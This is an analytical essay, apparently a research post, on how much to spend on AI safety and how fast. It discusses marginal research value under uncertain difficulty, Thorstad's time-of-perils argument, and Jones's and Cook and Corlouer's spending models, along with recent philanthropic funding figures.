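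When the total is small, dividing by *x* raises this value, but p(1 − p) lowers it. The table compares totals of 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years, with *D* set at 10,000.

| b | Width of the range with an 80% chance of containing the true difficulty | Chance of success after 1,000 years of work | Value of one more year at 1,000, relative to 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | A factor of about 6,600 | 24% | 7.3 |
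| 1 | A factor of 81 | 9% | 3.3 |
| 2 | A factor of 9 | 1% | 0.4 |

With wide uncertainty about the difficulty, extra work is worth more when the total amount of work is small, even though success is less likely. If people know the difficulty to within a factor of about 16, extra work is worth more when the total is large. Similarly, according to the reply, someone who draws the S-curve against effort itself needs a very good understanding of the problem and justified confidence in that understanding. Only the top row meets Cotton-Barratt's test for ignorance.

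The value of extra work therefore depends on why someone is pessimistic. If she expects failure because AI will arrive before people have done much safety work, an extra year may be unusually valuable. But if she is pessimistic because she thinks the problem is harder than others do, she faces the same *x* as they do, and p(1 − p) lowers the value of her work.

### Choosing which difficulty to work on

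Since extra work achieves most where the outcome is still open, researchers may choose to work as if the problem were of medium difficulty, even if they think it more likely to be very easy or very hard. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) described this choice with three scenarios:

- In the optimistic scenario, existing techniques are already largely sufficient for alignment. Examples are training on human feedback and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns partly from AI feedback based on written principles.
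- In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it.
- In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

Anthropic expected safety research to have the most impact in the intermediate scenario. In its easier versions, improving techniques such as Constitutional AI might be enough. In the harder ones, the best hope seemed to be mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a neural network produces its behaviour. In the pessimistic scenario, the company's task would be to collect evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe and raise the alarm.

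Anthropic gave no probabilities, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose the optimistic scenario has a 40% chance and a 1% risk, the intermediate one a 20% chance and a 50% risk, and the pessimistic one a 40% chance and a 99% risk. The average risk is then 50%. Work that adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a good outcome in every scenario lowers the average risk by 0.58 percentage points, and 0.50 of these come from the intermediate scenario, though it is half as likely as either of the others. A researcher who can specialise would therefore reduce the average risk most by working on the intermediate scenario, unless her work would be about 12 times as effective in one of the others.

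An effort large enough to change the odds in the pessimistic scenario could reach that threshold. If evidence of danger led to a halt that raised the chance of success there from 1% to 17%, the average chance across scenarios would rise by more than six percentage points. Anthropic's plan to raise the alarm therefore makes sense even though ordinary research would achieve little in that scenario. The company's emphasis on the middle scenario warrants some caution, since that is also where a safety-minded AI developer has the best case for existing.

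The evidence since 2023 seems to count against both extremes, but not strongly enough to exclude either. One of the two essays discussed under serial depth found that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, which would be a little less likely if alignment were impossible. But both essays also said that much of the work was unfinished, which is hard to reconcile with existing techniques being enough. The evidence also has a more basic limit. As Anthropic pointed out, the most pessimistic scenarios could look like optimistic ones until someone builds very powerful AI.

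Suppose the good behaviour of current models had a 90% chance of appearing in the optimistic scenario, 70% in the intermediate one and 60% in the pessimistic one. After seeing it, the researcher should lower her average risk estimate from 50% to 42%. But the gain from her work falls only from 0.58 to 0.55 points, because the evidence mostly shifts probability from the pessimistic scenario to the optimistic one, and extra work achieves little in either. Good or bad news about AI can therefore change someone's risk estimate a lot without much changing how hard she should work on safety.

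Researchers can work on the intermediate scenario without believing in it. Someone who assumes cooperative companies, a slow takeoff, honest models and a competent government, because she thinks everything is lost otherwise, may end up planning for a very unlikely scenario. If each assumption has a 40% chance of being true and they are independent, all four hold only 2.6% of the time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that researchers may reasonably assume a fast takeoff when they choose technical problems, but that people who set strategy shouldn't, because their decisions can change how likely a fast takeoff is. For the same reason, a government deciding whether to allow a more powerful AI shouldn't assume that the problem is of medium difficulty.

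### If the danger continues in every century

Log-odds describe how the risk affects Δ, the change in the chance of success. The risk can also affect V, the value of success, because a world that survives AI may soon face something else just as dangerous. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) extended a model by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski and used this point to argue that high risk estimates usually weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

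In the simplest version, each century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, every century has the same risk of extinction *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

With a 20% risk per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Now suppose someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − f)r, and leaves later risks unchanged. She adds *fr* to the chance of surviving this century. Survival is worth *v* for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for those that follow, which comes to v/r. Her contribution is therefore

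fr × v/r = fv

Halving the risk from 20% to 10% is worth as much as halving it from 2% to 1%, because survival is worth a tenth as much when the risk is ten times higher. If a researcher instead cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, her work is worth a hundredth as much at a 20% risk per century as at 0.2%.

The success curve makes the pessimist's position worse, because the value of extra work now falls as the risk rises. Work that adds *k* to the log-odds of success removes about a fraction *k*(1 − *r*) of the risk, so in this model it is worth about *k*(1 − *r*)*v*. When *k* is 0.1, that is 0.099*v* at a risk of 1%, 0.05*v* at 50% and 0.001*v* at 99%. The value no longer peaks at a risk of 50%.

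Thorstad then tried more generous assumptions. If each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century, compared with 50 present centuries if the risk is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950 present centuries. If every century has the same value, even cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth only five ninths of a century.

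He disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than work on problems such as poverty. The value of reducing it could still be large. With eight billion people, a century of human existence is about 800 billion years of life. Cutting the risk by a trillionth is then worth less than one year of life, but cutting it by a millionth is worth 800,000 years. *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the argument, also accepts that reducing existential risk may be valuable, though perhaps not astronomically so.

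The usual reply is the *time of perils* hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that new technologies have made the present unusually dangerous, and that the risk will fall to a low level if humanity learns to manage them. Suppose the danger lasts *N* centuries, counting this one, and the risk then drops to *r*ₗ. The later, safer period is worth v(1 − rₗ)/rₗ, which Thorstad calls V_safe. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* is worth

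fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The part before the plus sign covers the dangerous centuries and cannot exceed *fv*. The rest is the added chance of surviving this century, times the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous ones, times the value of the safe period. The table applies this formula to cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from a starting risk of 20%. Values are in centuries of human existence.

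| Dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 century | 2.0 | 20 | 200 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

Reducing the risk is worth vastly more than one century only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. If the period lasts one century, cutting the risk by a given fraction is worth more when the risk is higher. If it lasts five centuries, the value of reaching safety rises with the estimated risk up to 20% per century, then falls.

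Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is probably false. It has some plausibility for AI, because much of the danger may come from the first systems that are more capable than people, and trustworthy AI might help society prevent other catastrophes. But the same AI could speed up the invention of new weapons, and people might have to keep every later generation of AI under control. Reducing the risk from AI is worth a great deal if one success solves the problem permanently, but far less if the work has to be repeated every century.

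### Whether one person can avert it

All of these estimates concern how much the work changes the chance of success, which people easily confuse with the chance of a catastrophe. The confusion often arises when critics call AI safety a "Pascal's mugging", meaning giving up something real for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Supporters then reply that the risk is much too high for that. The philosopher Thornley argued in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high* (April 2026) that both sides were wrong.

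He imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger in an alley promises to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for a wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to pay, because the stranger is almost certainly lying. Similarly, a high risk from AI gives one person a reason to work on reducing it only if she has a reasonable chance of making the difference.

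Thornley thinks she does, because the outcome is still open and almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head of an AI company. That is weak support. If each of four people has a 10% chance of passing her argument on, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching the leader. If it then has a 1% chance of changing a decision, and the changed decision has a 1% chance of averting the catastrophe, her chance of averting it this way is 1 in 100 million. She could do better by talking to officials directly. One reader of the post thought this was easier and more useful than most people suppose.

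Another reader replied to Thornley that people who mention the high risk are usually discussing what governments should do. It is fairly safe to assume that a government can reduce a large risk, so in that case the size of the risk is a good answer to the objection. Thornley accepted this for governments, but thought the assumption that one person can reduce the risk was too doubtful to leave unstated. A third participant argued that small contributions can add up. If 10,000 people each lower the risk by one in a million, together they lower it by about a percentage point, and it would be foolish for all of them to stay away because each contribution is so small.

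The p(1 − p) rule gives a rough estimate of the chance that one researcher's work averts a catastrophe. Suppose people will do 10,000 researcher-years of safety work before AI arrives, and one more year adds 1/10,000 to the log-odds of avoiding catastrophe. For that extra year, the chance is about 1 in 40,000 if the risk is 50%, and about 1 in 110,000 if it is 90%. At 99% it is about one in a million, the same as at 1%. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* observes that people routinely insure or protect themselves against one-in-a-million risks, so even the lowest of these chances is no reason to dismiss the work as a Pascal's mugging.

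Her work could also do harm, for example by making AI more capable or by giving a company false confidence in an unsafe model. If her year has a 60% chance of adding 1/10,000 to the log-odds and a 40% chance of subtracting the same amount, her expected effect at a risk of 50% falls from 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 200,000.

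## How much to spend on AI safety, and how fast

A single researcher can take the field's total effort as given, but governments and large foundations help determine it. They have to choose how much to spend in total and how much of that to spend now. Economists usually treat the first choice as trading present consumption for a longer life. The second choice resembles that of an investor who must use up her savings before an unknown date.

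### What a 1% risk is worth avoiding

American regulators value preventing one death at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). If that risk is spread over 20 years, each person should be willing to pay up to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per head. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from this calculation, which counts only people now alive and so avoids the dispute Thorstad raised over the value of the far future.

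Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. He argues that people have accepted large losses to avoid a risk smaller than the one many experts see in AI, though he doesn't claim that the United States gave up the right amount.

The $100,000 is the most that people would pay to remove the whole risk. It doesn't show that money can remove it, and the full model is mainly an attempt to account for how far spending can reduce the risk.

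### Jones's full model

In the model, a typical person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and spending on safety *x*. After a period of *T* years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption during the period, δ(x) is the risk of extinction, V is the value of the life that follows if people survive, and β discounts that later life by 1% a year. At the best level of spending, the last dollar taken from consumption costs exactly as much satisfaction as it gains by making survival more likely:

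u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Money can remove only part of the risk, and each extra dollar removes less than the one before. If people spend a share *s* of GDP every year for *T* years, the remaining risk is

δ = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × (1 − ξ)^(sT)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. A fraction φ of it is removable, and ξ is the share of that removable part that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline assumes a 1% risk, a ten-year period, and a value of 0.5 for both φ and ξ. Spending one year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Spending a second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of spending can cut it below 0.5%.

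The table gives his main results, changing one assumption at a time.

| Case | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk, % | Share of removable risk removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67 | 67% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 | 44% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 | 80% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 | 33% |
| 80% of the risk is removable | 20.8 | 0.39 | 76% |
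| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 | 15% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 | 87% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 | 44% |
| Life valued at $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62 | 75% |
| Five-year period | 16.9 | 0.78 | 44% |
| Twenty-year period | 10.2 | 0.62 | 76% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 | 87% |

Spending rises with the size of the risk, but less than proportionally once it substantially reduces consumption. Spending is low when money achieves little, rises as money becomes more effective, and falls again when money is very effective, because a smaller sum then achieves most of the benefit. A shorter deadline raises the share of GDP spent each year but lowers the total. People spend about 85% of one year's GDP over five years, and about two years' GDP over twenty.

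Jones then drew 10 million random combinations of the assumptions, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and the effectiveness ξ anywhere from 0 to 0.99. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs. In another 33.1% it was zero, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending could do little to reduce it. When he let the risk go up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best level was at least 1% in 86.5% of the runs. He concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile in most cases.

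### A problem with the published shares

These shares are hard to reconcile with the calculation Jones started from. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 a person. By this test, people should spend nothing in the baseline, yet the table shows them spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years.

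The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones's equation compares the value of later life, measured in years of consumption, with the cost of one year's spending, even though the spending continues for the whole period and all of it contributes to the fall in risk. Solving the equation with only one year's cost reproduces his published figures. His August 2025 slides contain the same equation, so the problem isn't confined to the first draft.

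If the cost of every year is counted, each result for a ten-year period applies to a risk ten times as large. The best share to spend is then 8.3% of GDP a year at a 5% risk, 15.8% at 10% and 23.2% at 20%. With Jones's baseline effectiveness, the best amount is zero for any risk below about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, any spending would be worthwhile in only about 15% of his random draws, or about half in the version with risks of up to 10%.

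The correction makes the answer depend much more on the risk estimate. Someone who accepts the 10% median from the latest AI Impacts survey can still defend spending a large share of GDP, but at the 1% from Metaculus she can't, unless she thinks spending is more effective than Jones assumed or gives some weight to future generations.

### Actual spending, and what money can buy

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, the most complete recent count of philanthropic spending, lists the main funders' gifts in 2025 and expected gifts in 2026. These add up to about $0.55 billion for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Both totals are approximate, because many entries are estimates and some money is counted twice when one funder gives through another. The totals exclude spending by AI companies and governments.

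One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. That is about 170 times the philanthropic total for 2026. Even if companies and governments together spent ten times as much as philanthropists, one per cent of GDP would be about 16 times what all three spent combined. Jones told Gilson that he couldn't give the right number, but it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

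The comparison is a little unfair, because "spending" in Jones's model needn't mean paying researchers. The 4% of GDP in the pandemic was mostly lost output. If governments slowed AI development, the lost growth would also count as spending on safety, and it could easily exceed every research budget. In his slides, Jones lists three possible measures: slowing down, concentrating on narrow AI for uses such as medical research, and taxing AI chips to pay for safety research. He leaves open which would work.

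That is the model's weakest point. Jones has no data on ξ, so he draws it at random from nearly the whole possible range. Evidence would be hard to get, because nobody can observe how much an extra billion dollars lowers the chance of something that has never happened. The MIT study described earlier doesn't provide it, because its experts were told to assume cost-effective countermeasures and didn't say what a given sum would achieve.

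The shape of the returns may matter even more than their size. Under Jones's formula, the first billion dollars is hardly better spent than the thousandth. In his baseline, the $1.8 billion that philanthropists expect to give in 2026 lowers the risk by about 1 in 5 million. Suppose instead that returns are logarithmic, as in Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty. Ten years of giving at the 2026 rate come to $18 billion, and a year's GDP is $31 trillion. Let the increase from one to the other still lower a 1% risk by a quarter of a point, so that the total effect is the same as in Jones's baseline. With 340 million Americans and $10 million a life, extra spending is then worthwhile up to a total of

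0.0025 / ln(31,000 / 18) × 340 million × $10 million ≈ $1.1 trillion

Over ten years, that is about $110 billion a year, or just over a third of 1% of GDP. In his slides, Jones calls $100 billion a year straightforward to justify. The logarithmic version supports that figure even at a 1% risk, because the first few hundred billion dollars provide most of the benefit, while his own formula, with the cost of every year included, gives zero.

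A simpler test doesn't need the formula. Two billion dollars is about $6 for each American. If we value a life at $10 million, spending that much pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 1.7 million. It is hard to argue that the present field achieves less than that, unless some of its work does harm. This makes a strong case for spending more than philanthropists now give, but the case for spending 1% of GDP depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

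### A model for funders

A foundation that has already set money aside for AI safety has to decide how fast to spend it. If it waits, its savings earn interest, and it may later know better what to fund. But if AI arrives first, the savings can't help prevent a catastrophe. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a model to find the best rate of spending. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk. Every year she spends some of it on research and some on influence, and invests the rest.

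Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence is the degree of control that safety-minded people have over how companies and governments develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or through laws. The funder's position at any time consists of three stocks: money *M*, research *R* and influence *I*. They change each year as follows:

change in M = r × M − x_R − x_I

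change in R = x_R^η_R × R^α_R − d_R × R

change in I = c × x_I^η_I × I^α_I − d_I × I

Money grows at the rate *r* and falls with spending on research, x_R, and on influence, x_I. The exponents η are below 1, so doubling a year's spending less than doubles what it buys. The exponents α determine whether adding to research or influence becomes cheaper or more expensive as it accumulates. The terms with *d* represent depreciation, the share of each stock that becomes useless every year. The factor *c* falls over time because influence costs more as more people compete for it.

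The two stocks together determine the funder's *preparedness*:

S = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ is the relative importance of research, and ρ measures how well one stock can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is very low, the scarcer stock limits what the other can achieve, as when a method for aligning AI is of little use because no company will adopt it. Cook set ρ to 0.3.

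If AGI arrives when preparedness is *S*, the chance of success is the S-shaped curve of the previous section:

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

The technical appendix on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website omits the "1 /", which would make every probability greater than 1, but a simplified version of the system on the same page includes it. *l* is the steepness of the curve, and S₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance. The funder maximises the sum of p(t) × Q(t) over all dates, with success losing 2% of its value for every year of delay. This discount mostly reflects the risk that another disaster will make the work pointless before AGI arrives.

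A computer searches for the spending schedule that a funder can't improve by moving a dollar between years or between research and influence. Any money left when AGI arrives is treated as worthless.

### The inputs and how fast past work loses its value

The table shows the main guesses.

| Input | Guess in 2022 | What it means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting money | $4 billion | Funds committed to reducing AI risk |
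| Growth of money | 20% a year, falling towards 8.5% | Early growth comes partly from new donors |
| Returns to research spending, η_R | 0.3 | Doubling a year's spending buys 1.23 times as much |
| Returns to influence spending, η_I | 0.2 | Doubling a year's spending buys 1.15 times as much |
| Depreciation of research | 3% a year | Half is useless after about 23 years |
| Depreciation of influence | 25% a year | Half is useless after 2.8 years |
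| Influence per dollar, compared with 2015 | 0.6 in 2022, eventually 0.02 | It becomes up to 50 times as expensive |
| Success if AGI arrives at once | 25% (easy), 10% (medium), 4% (hard) | Sets the starting point on the curve |

The best spending rates are high because the exponents are low. Money that grows 20% a year for five years becomes 2.5 times as much, but with an exponent of 0.3 it buys only 1.3 times as much research in the year a funder spends it. The first dollars she spends each year also buy the most research, and she loses that advantage in any year she waits. With the same exponent, spending $100 million in each of two years gets her 62% more research than spending $200 million in one.

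Influence depreciates much faster than research. After five years, 86% of the research is still useful, but only 29% of the influence is. Influence fades because the companies that listen to safety researchers may fall behind others that don't. This is a reason to buy influence shortly before AGI arrives, but its rising price is a reason to buy it early.

To estimate how quickly research stops being useful, Cook asked what fraction of current work on large language models would still be useful if AGI didn't arrive until 2050. He guessed between 1% and 30%, which means losing between 12% and 3% of it a year. His choice of 3% is at the favourable end of that range. At 12%, only 55% of the research would still be useful after five years. The mixed record of research from the 2010s doesn't show which rate is closer to the truth.

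### How fast to spend

Cook and Corlouer solved the model for three levels of difficulty and three dates by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. In each cell, the first figure is the average share of her capital the funder should spend per year from 2022 to 2030. The second is how much higher her discounted chance of success is than if she spent 4% a year forever.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
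| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | about 25%; 37.6% higher | about 18%; 18.4% higher | about 15%; 11.8% higher |
| Medium | about 30%; 39.3% higher | about 12%; 14.9% higher | about 10%; 12.0% higher |
| Hard | about 35%; 12.3% higher | about 8%; 5.9% higher | 5–6.5%; 1.6% higher |

The spending rates are approximate readings from graphs, and the essay gives slightly different values for some cells in different places. In all nine cases, the rates are above the community's actual rate at the time, which was at most 3% a year. The funder should usually split the money about evenly between research and influence.

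If the problem is harder, a funder should spend faster with a 2030 median but more slowly with a 2040 or 2050 median. Both results follow from the S-curve. At the start, one unit of preparedness raises the chance of success by about 3.8 percentage points in the easy case but by only about 0.2 in the hard case, where the curve is flatter and success is much less likely.

If the problem is hard and AGI is probably 20 or 30 years away, the funder loses little by waiting. Early spending would hardly help even if AGI arrived soon, and by saving she can afford a much larger effort later, which may reach the steep part of the curve. If the problem is hard and AGI will probably arrive by 2030, her savings have no time to grow. Her only chance of reaching the steep part is to spend heavily at once, and each unit of preparedness makes the next one more valuable. If the problem is easy, she is already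 on a steeper part of the curve. Early work is then useful insurance when timelines are long, but when they are short she reaches diminishing returns after less spending.

She spends fastest in the hard case with a 2030 median, at 35% a year, but this improves her prospects by only 12.3% in relative terms, compared with 39.3% at medium difficulty. The gain is smaller because even spending at that rate leaves her near the bottom of the curve.

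Her starting capital matters for the same reason. In Cook and Corlouer's standard case, her discounted chance of success is 0.317. It falls to 0.092 if she has a tenth of the money and rises to 0.668 if she has ten times as much. A rich funder should also spend a larger share of her money each year, because she can reach the steep part of the curve, while a poor one should save.

These figures also imply that 10 per cent more capital, or $400 million, raises the discounted chance of success by 1.5 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, $31 trillion lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points. Spending is therefore more than 400,000 times as effective per dollar under Cook and Corlouer's assumption. Some of the gap is justified, because they consider the first few billion dollars and only those worlds in which effort can change the outcome. But nobody has data that would rule out either assumption.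 If Cook and Corlouer's is even roughly right, governments should be spending far more than any philanthropist can afford.

It remains unexplained why the funder should spend faster both if research becomes cheaper as it accumulates, perhaps because more people can work in parallel, and if it becomes more expensive. Cook and Corlouer call the second case "highly serial" and leave it for later work. But their equation only makes serial research expensive. It sets no minimum number of years, so a rich enough funder could finish one of Soares's 25-year lines of thought in a few months.

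### The value of a late warning

People may learn that AGI is close before it arrives, for example because a leading company has built it and is holding it back over safety concerns. Cook and Corlouer call such a warning a *fire alarm*. If the warning lasts six months and the funder can spend 10% of her remaining money in that time, her discounted chance of success is 36% higher than without any warning. If the warning lasts a year and she can spend 20%, her chance is 56% higher.

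Those gains are surprisingly large, since the inputs assume that doubling the research budget after the alarm yields only about 4% more research. The figures are also suspect because the exponent on research spending is 0.3 before the alarm and 0.05 after it, which makes the comparison between early and late research depend on the units of money. Measuring the same spending in thousands of dollars instead of millions cuts the value of late research, relative to early research, to about a third of what it was. The main grid doesn't have this problem because it assumes no alarm.

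The effect on earlier spending is also unclear. In the main results, the prospect of a warning raises the best spending rate beforehand, but Cook writes in a later addition that leaving out the warning would probably have raised it. The exercise still suggests that a funder should decide in advance what she would buy in the last six months and make sure she can sell her investments quickly enough.

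### The value of better timelines

If the best spending rate depends so heavily on the date, forecasting the date should have some value. In *How important are accurate AI timelines*, Cook (2022) compared two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. He calculated how much a funder gains if she goes from being nearly certain of one to being nearly certain of the other and changes her spending to match.

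His summary gives a 40% gain for moving from the later forecast to the earlier one and 20% for moving the other way. But his worked example at medium difficulty has the larger gain in the opposite direction:

| Change of view | Success with the old schedule | Success with the new schedule | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| From 2039 to 2027 | 0.178 | 0.213 | 20% |
| From 2027 to 2039 | 0.127 | 0.172 | 35% |

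The summary probably reverses the two, because the rest of the essay also finds that people who are wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain. This makes sense within the model, where someone who wrongly expects AGI in 2027 spends her capital early and has little left for the 2030s, while someone who wrongly expects it in 2039 has at least done some of the work by 2027.

Small changes of opinion matter much less. The funder gains almost nothing by adjusting her schedule if her probability for the earlier forecast changes by less than ten percentage points, and she gains little even if it moves from 40% to 60%. A funder who already takes both forecasts seriously therefore has little need to refine them, and forecasting is useful to her mainly for catching a large mistake.

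Cook also made the comparison for skills, staff and trust, which a team can either build up or use in a burst of direct work. Moving to the earlier forecast gave a gain of 18%, and moving to the later one gave 45%. A team that acts on a mistaken short timeline can lose even more here than with money, because these resources grow faster.

### Limits of the model

The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook writes that he spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". The grid's results assume those guesses are exactly right. When he later replaced nearly all of them with ranges, the best constant rate fell to 4–6% of capital a year. Among schedules that change once, the best was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These figures are rough too, because he ran few samples, but they are far below 35% and are a better guide for a funder who doesn't know how hard the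 problem is.

Cook and Corlouer think the model's biggest weakness, especially on long timelines, is how it treats other people's research. The model assumes that only the funder's spending adds to the stock of research, but universities, companies and governments also do safety work. If they do a lot of it later, she should spend more now, while she is still a large part of the field. If they solve the whole problem, her spending schedule doesn't matter.

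The model also leaves out the effect of AI progress on safety research. AI systems could make research much cheaper shortly before AGI arrives, which would favour saving. Cook and Corlouer thought that including this wouldn't change the results much, but their judgement is less convincing now that AI companies are using their own systems to do research. The funder in the model also can't delay AGI, however much influence she buys. And because she is the only funder, the model can't show how others might react to her, such as another foundation spending less because she spends more.

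A simpler model by Michael Dickens shows that the best spending rate depends heavily on the value of leftover money. In it, a funder chooses once a decade how much to spend on research, doesn't know how much research is enough, and can use whatever remains for other good purposes if AGI turns out to be friendly. If the median date for AGI is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% a year. If the median is ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year in the first decade and 1–2% after that. If it is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for 50 years.

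Dickens's highest rate is about as high as Cook and Corlouer's lowest. In an earlier version of Dickens's model, leftover money had no value, and the best rates were much higher. He also assumes that money turns into research at once and at any scale, so waiting does less harm than it would if each year's spending had its own diminishing returns. In both models, shorter timelines call for faster spending. A foundation that would otherwise give its money to global health has some reason to stay closer to Dickens's rates, while one that exists only to reduce AI risk has little reason to end up with money left over.

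### What has changed since 2022

Cook and Corlouer's starting capital of $4 billion was out of date within weeks. They chose it as a cautious share of the $32.3 billion they thought effective altruists held. More than half of that $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Fifteen percent of the remainder would have been about $2.3 billion.

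The money has since come back from other sources. The largest funder in the field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gets its money mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It spent $80 million on AI risk in 2021. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

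Large new donors are also appearing. The funder bulletin forecasts $350 million in 2026 through Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety in 2025. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, through investments as well as gifts. They may not reach that total, but a stock of $4 billion is clearly too low, since the field expects to give away almost half of that in 2026.

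The old complaint that funders spend at most 3% of their capital a year may therefore no longer be true. If donors have $20 billion for AI safety, $1.8 billion a year is 9% of their capital, and if they have $40 billion, it is 4.5%. Both rates are close to those Cook found best under broad uncertainty, and far below the 25–35% in the grid's 2030 column.

The 2030 column is now the relevant one for many people. In October 2022, the Metaculus median for AGI was 2040, and Cook and Corlouer treated 2030 as the short case. The Metaculus median is now late 2030. The column is also based on eight years of spending before the median date, while a funder who starts now has four. Someone who accepts the Metaculus forecast and the other inputs should probably spend at least as fast as the grid suggests. For someone who shares Ord's timelines, which have a median of 2038, the 2040 column is a better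 guide, and it gives 8–18%.

Funding has grown much less smoothly than in Cook and Corlouer's model, where the funder's capital grows in proportion to its current size, at a steadily falling rate. In practice, a few donors can multiply the total within a year or two, regardless of how much existing funders save. Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, to over $200 million, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

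If much more money is coming, an existing funder has less reason to save. Suppose the field spends $2 billion this year and will spend $6 billion in 2028. With Cook's exponent of 0.3, an extra dollar buys 2.2 times as much research this year as it would in 2028. If the funder invests the dollar at 8.5% a year instead, it grows by only 18% by then, so spending it now is still about 1.8 times as good. If the field's spending stays at $2 billion, investing would be slightly better, ignoring the chance that AGI arrives before the money is spent.

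Coefficient Giving gives a similar reason for hurrying. It expects more philanthropic money but doesn't know how much or when, and it wants organisations to be large enough by then to use it well. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, it considers money they receive today worth more than money they receive in two years. None of the models includes this effect. Coefficient Giving's other reason is that AI timelines have become shorter, though it thinks most of its work would be worth doing even if AI takes longer.

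It has changed its procedures accordingly. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides the main investigator, and it took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. It still turns down good proposals and says it is limited mainly by staff time. A best spending rate of 30% a year is therefore of little use to a funder who can't find and check enough projects, and even if the field should get that much money, it may not be able to absorb it.

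## Safety research done by AI systems, and in extra time before deployment

Cook and Corlouer's model leaves out AI systems that do safety research. If such systems arrive some time before AI becomes too dangerous to study, they could soon do far more research than people have done by then. Earlier human work would then matter mainly for how much it helps these systems.

### What to do before AI systems take over the research

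Suppose, for illustration, that people do 10,000 researcher-years of safety work before AI systems can do such research, and that the systems then do the equivalent of another 1,000,000 before anyone needs the results. One more researcher-year of ordinary human work would add about a millionth of the total. But making the later AI labour 1% more effective would add the equivalent of 10,000 researcher-years, as much as all the human research before automation.

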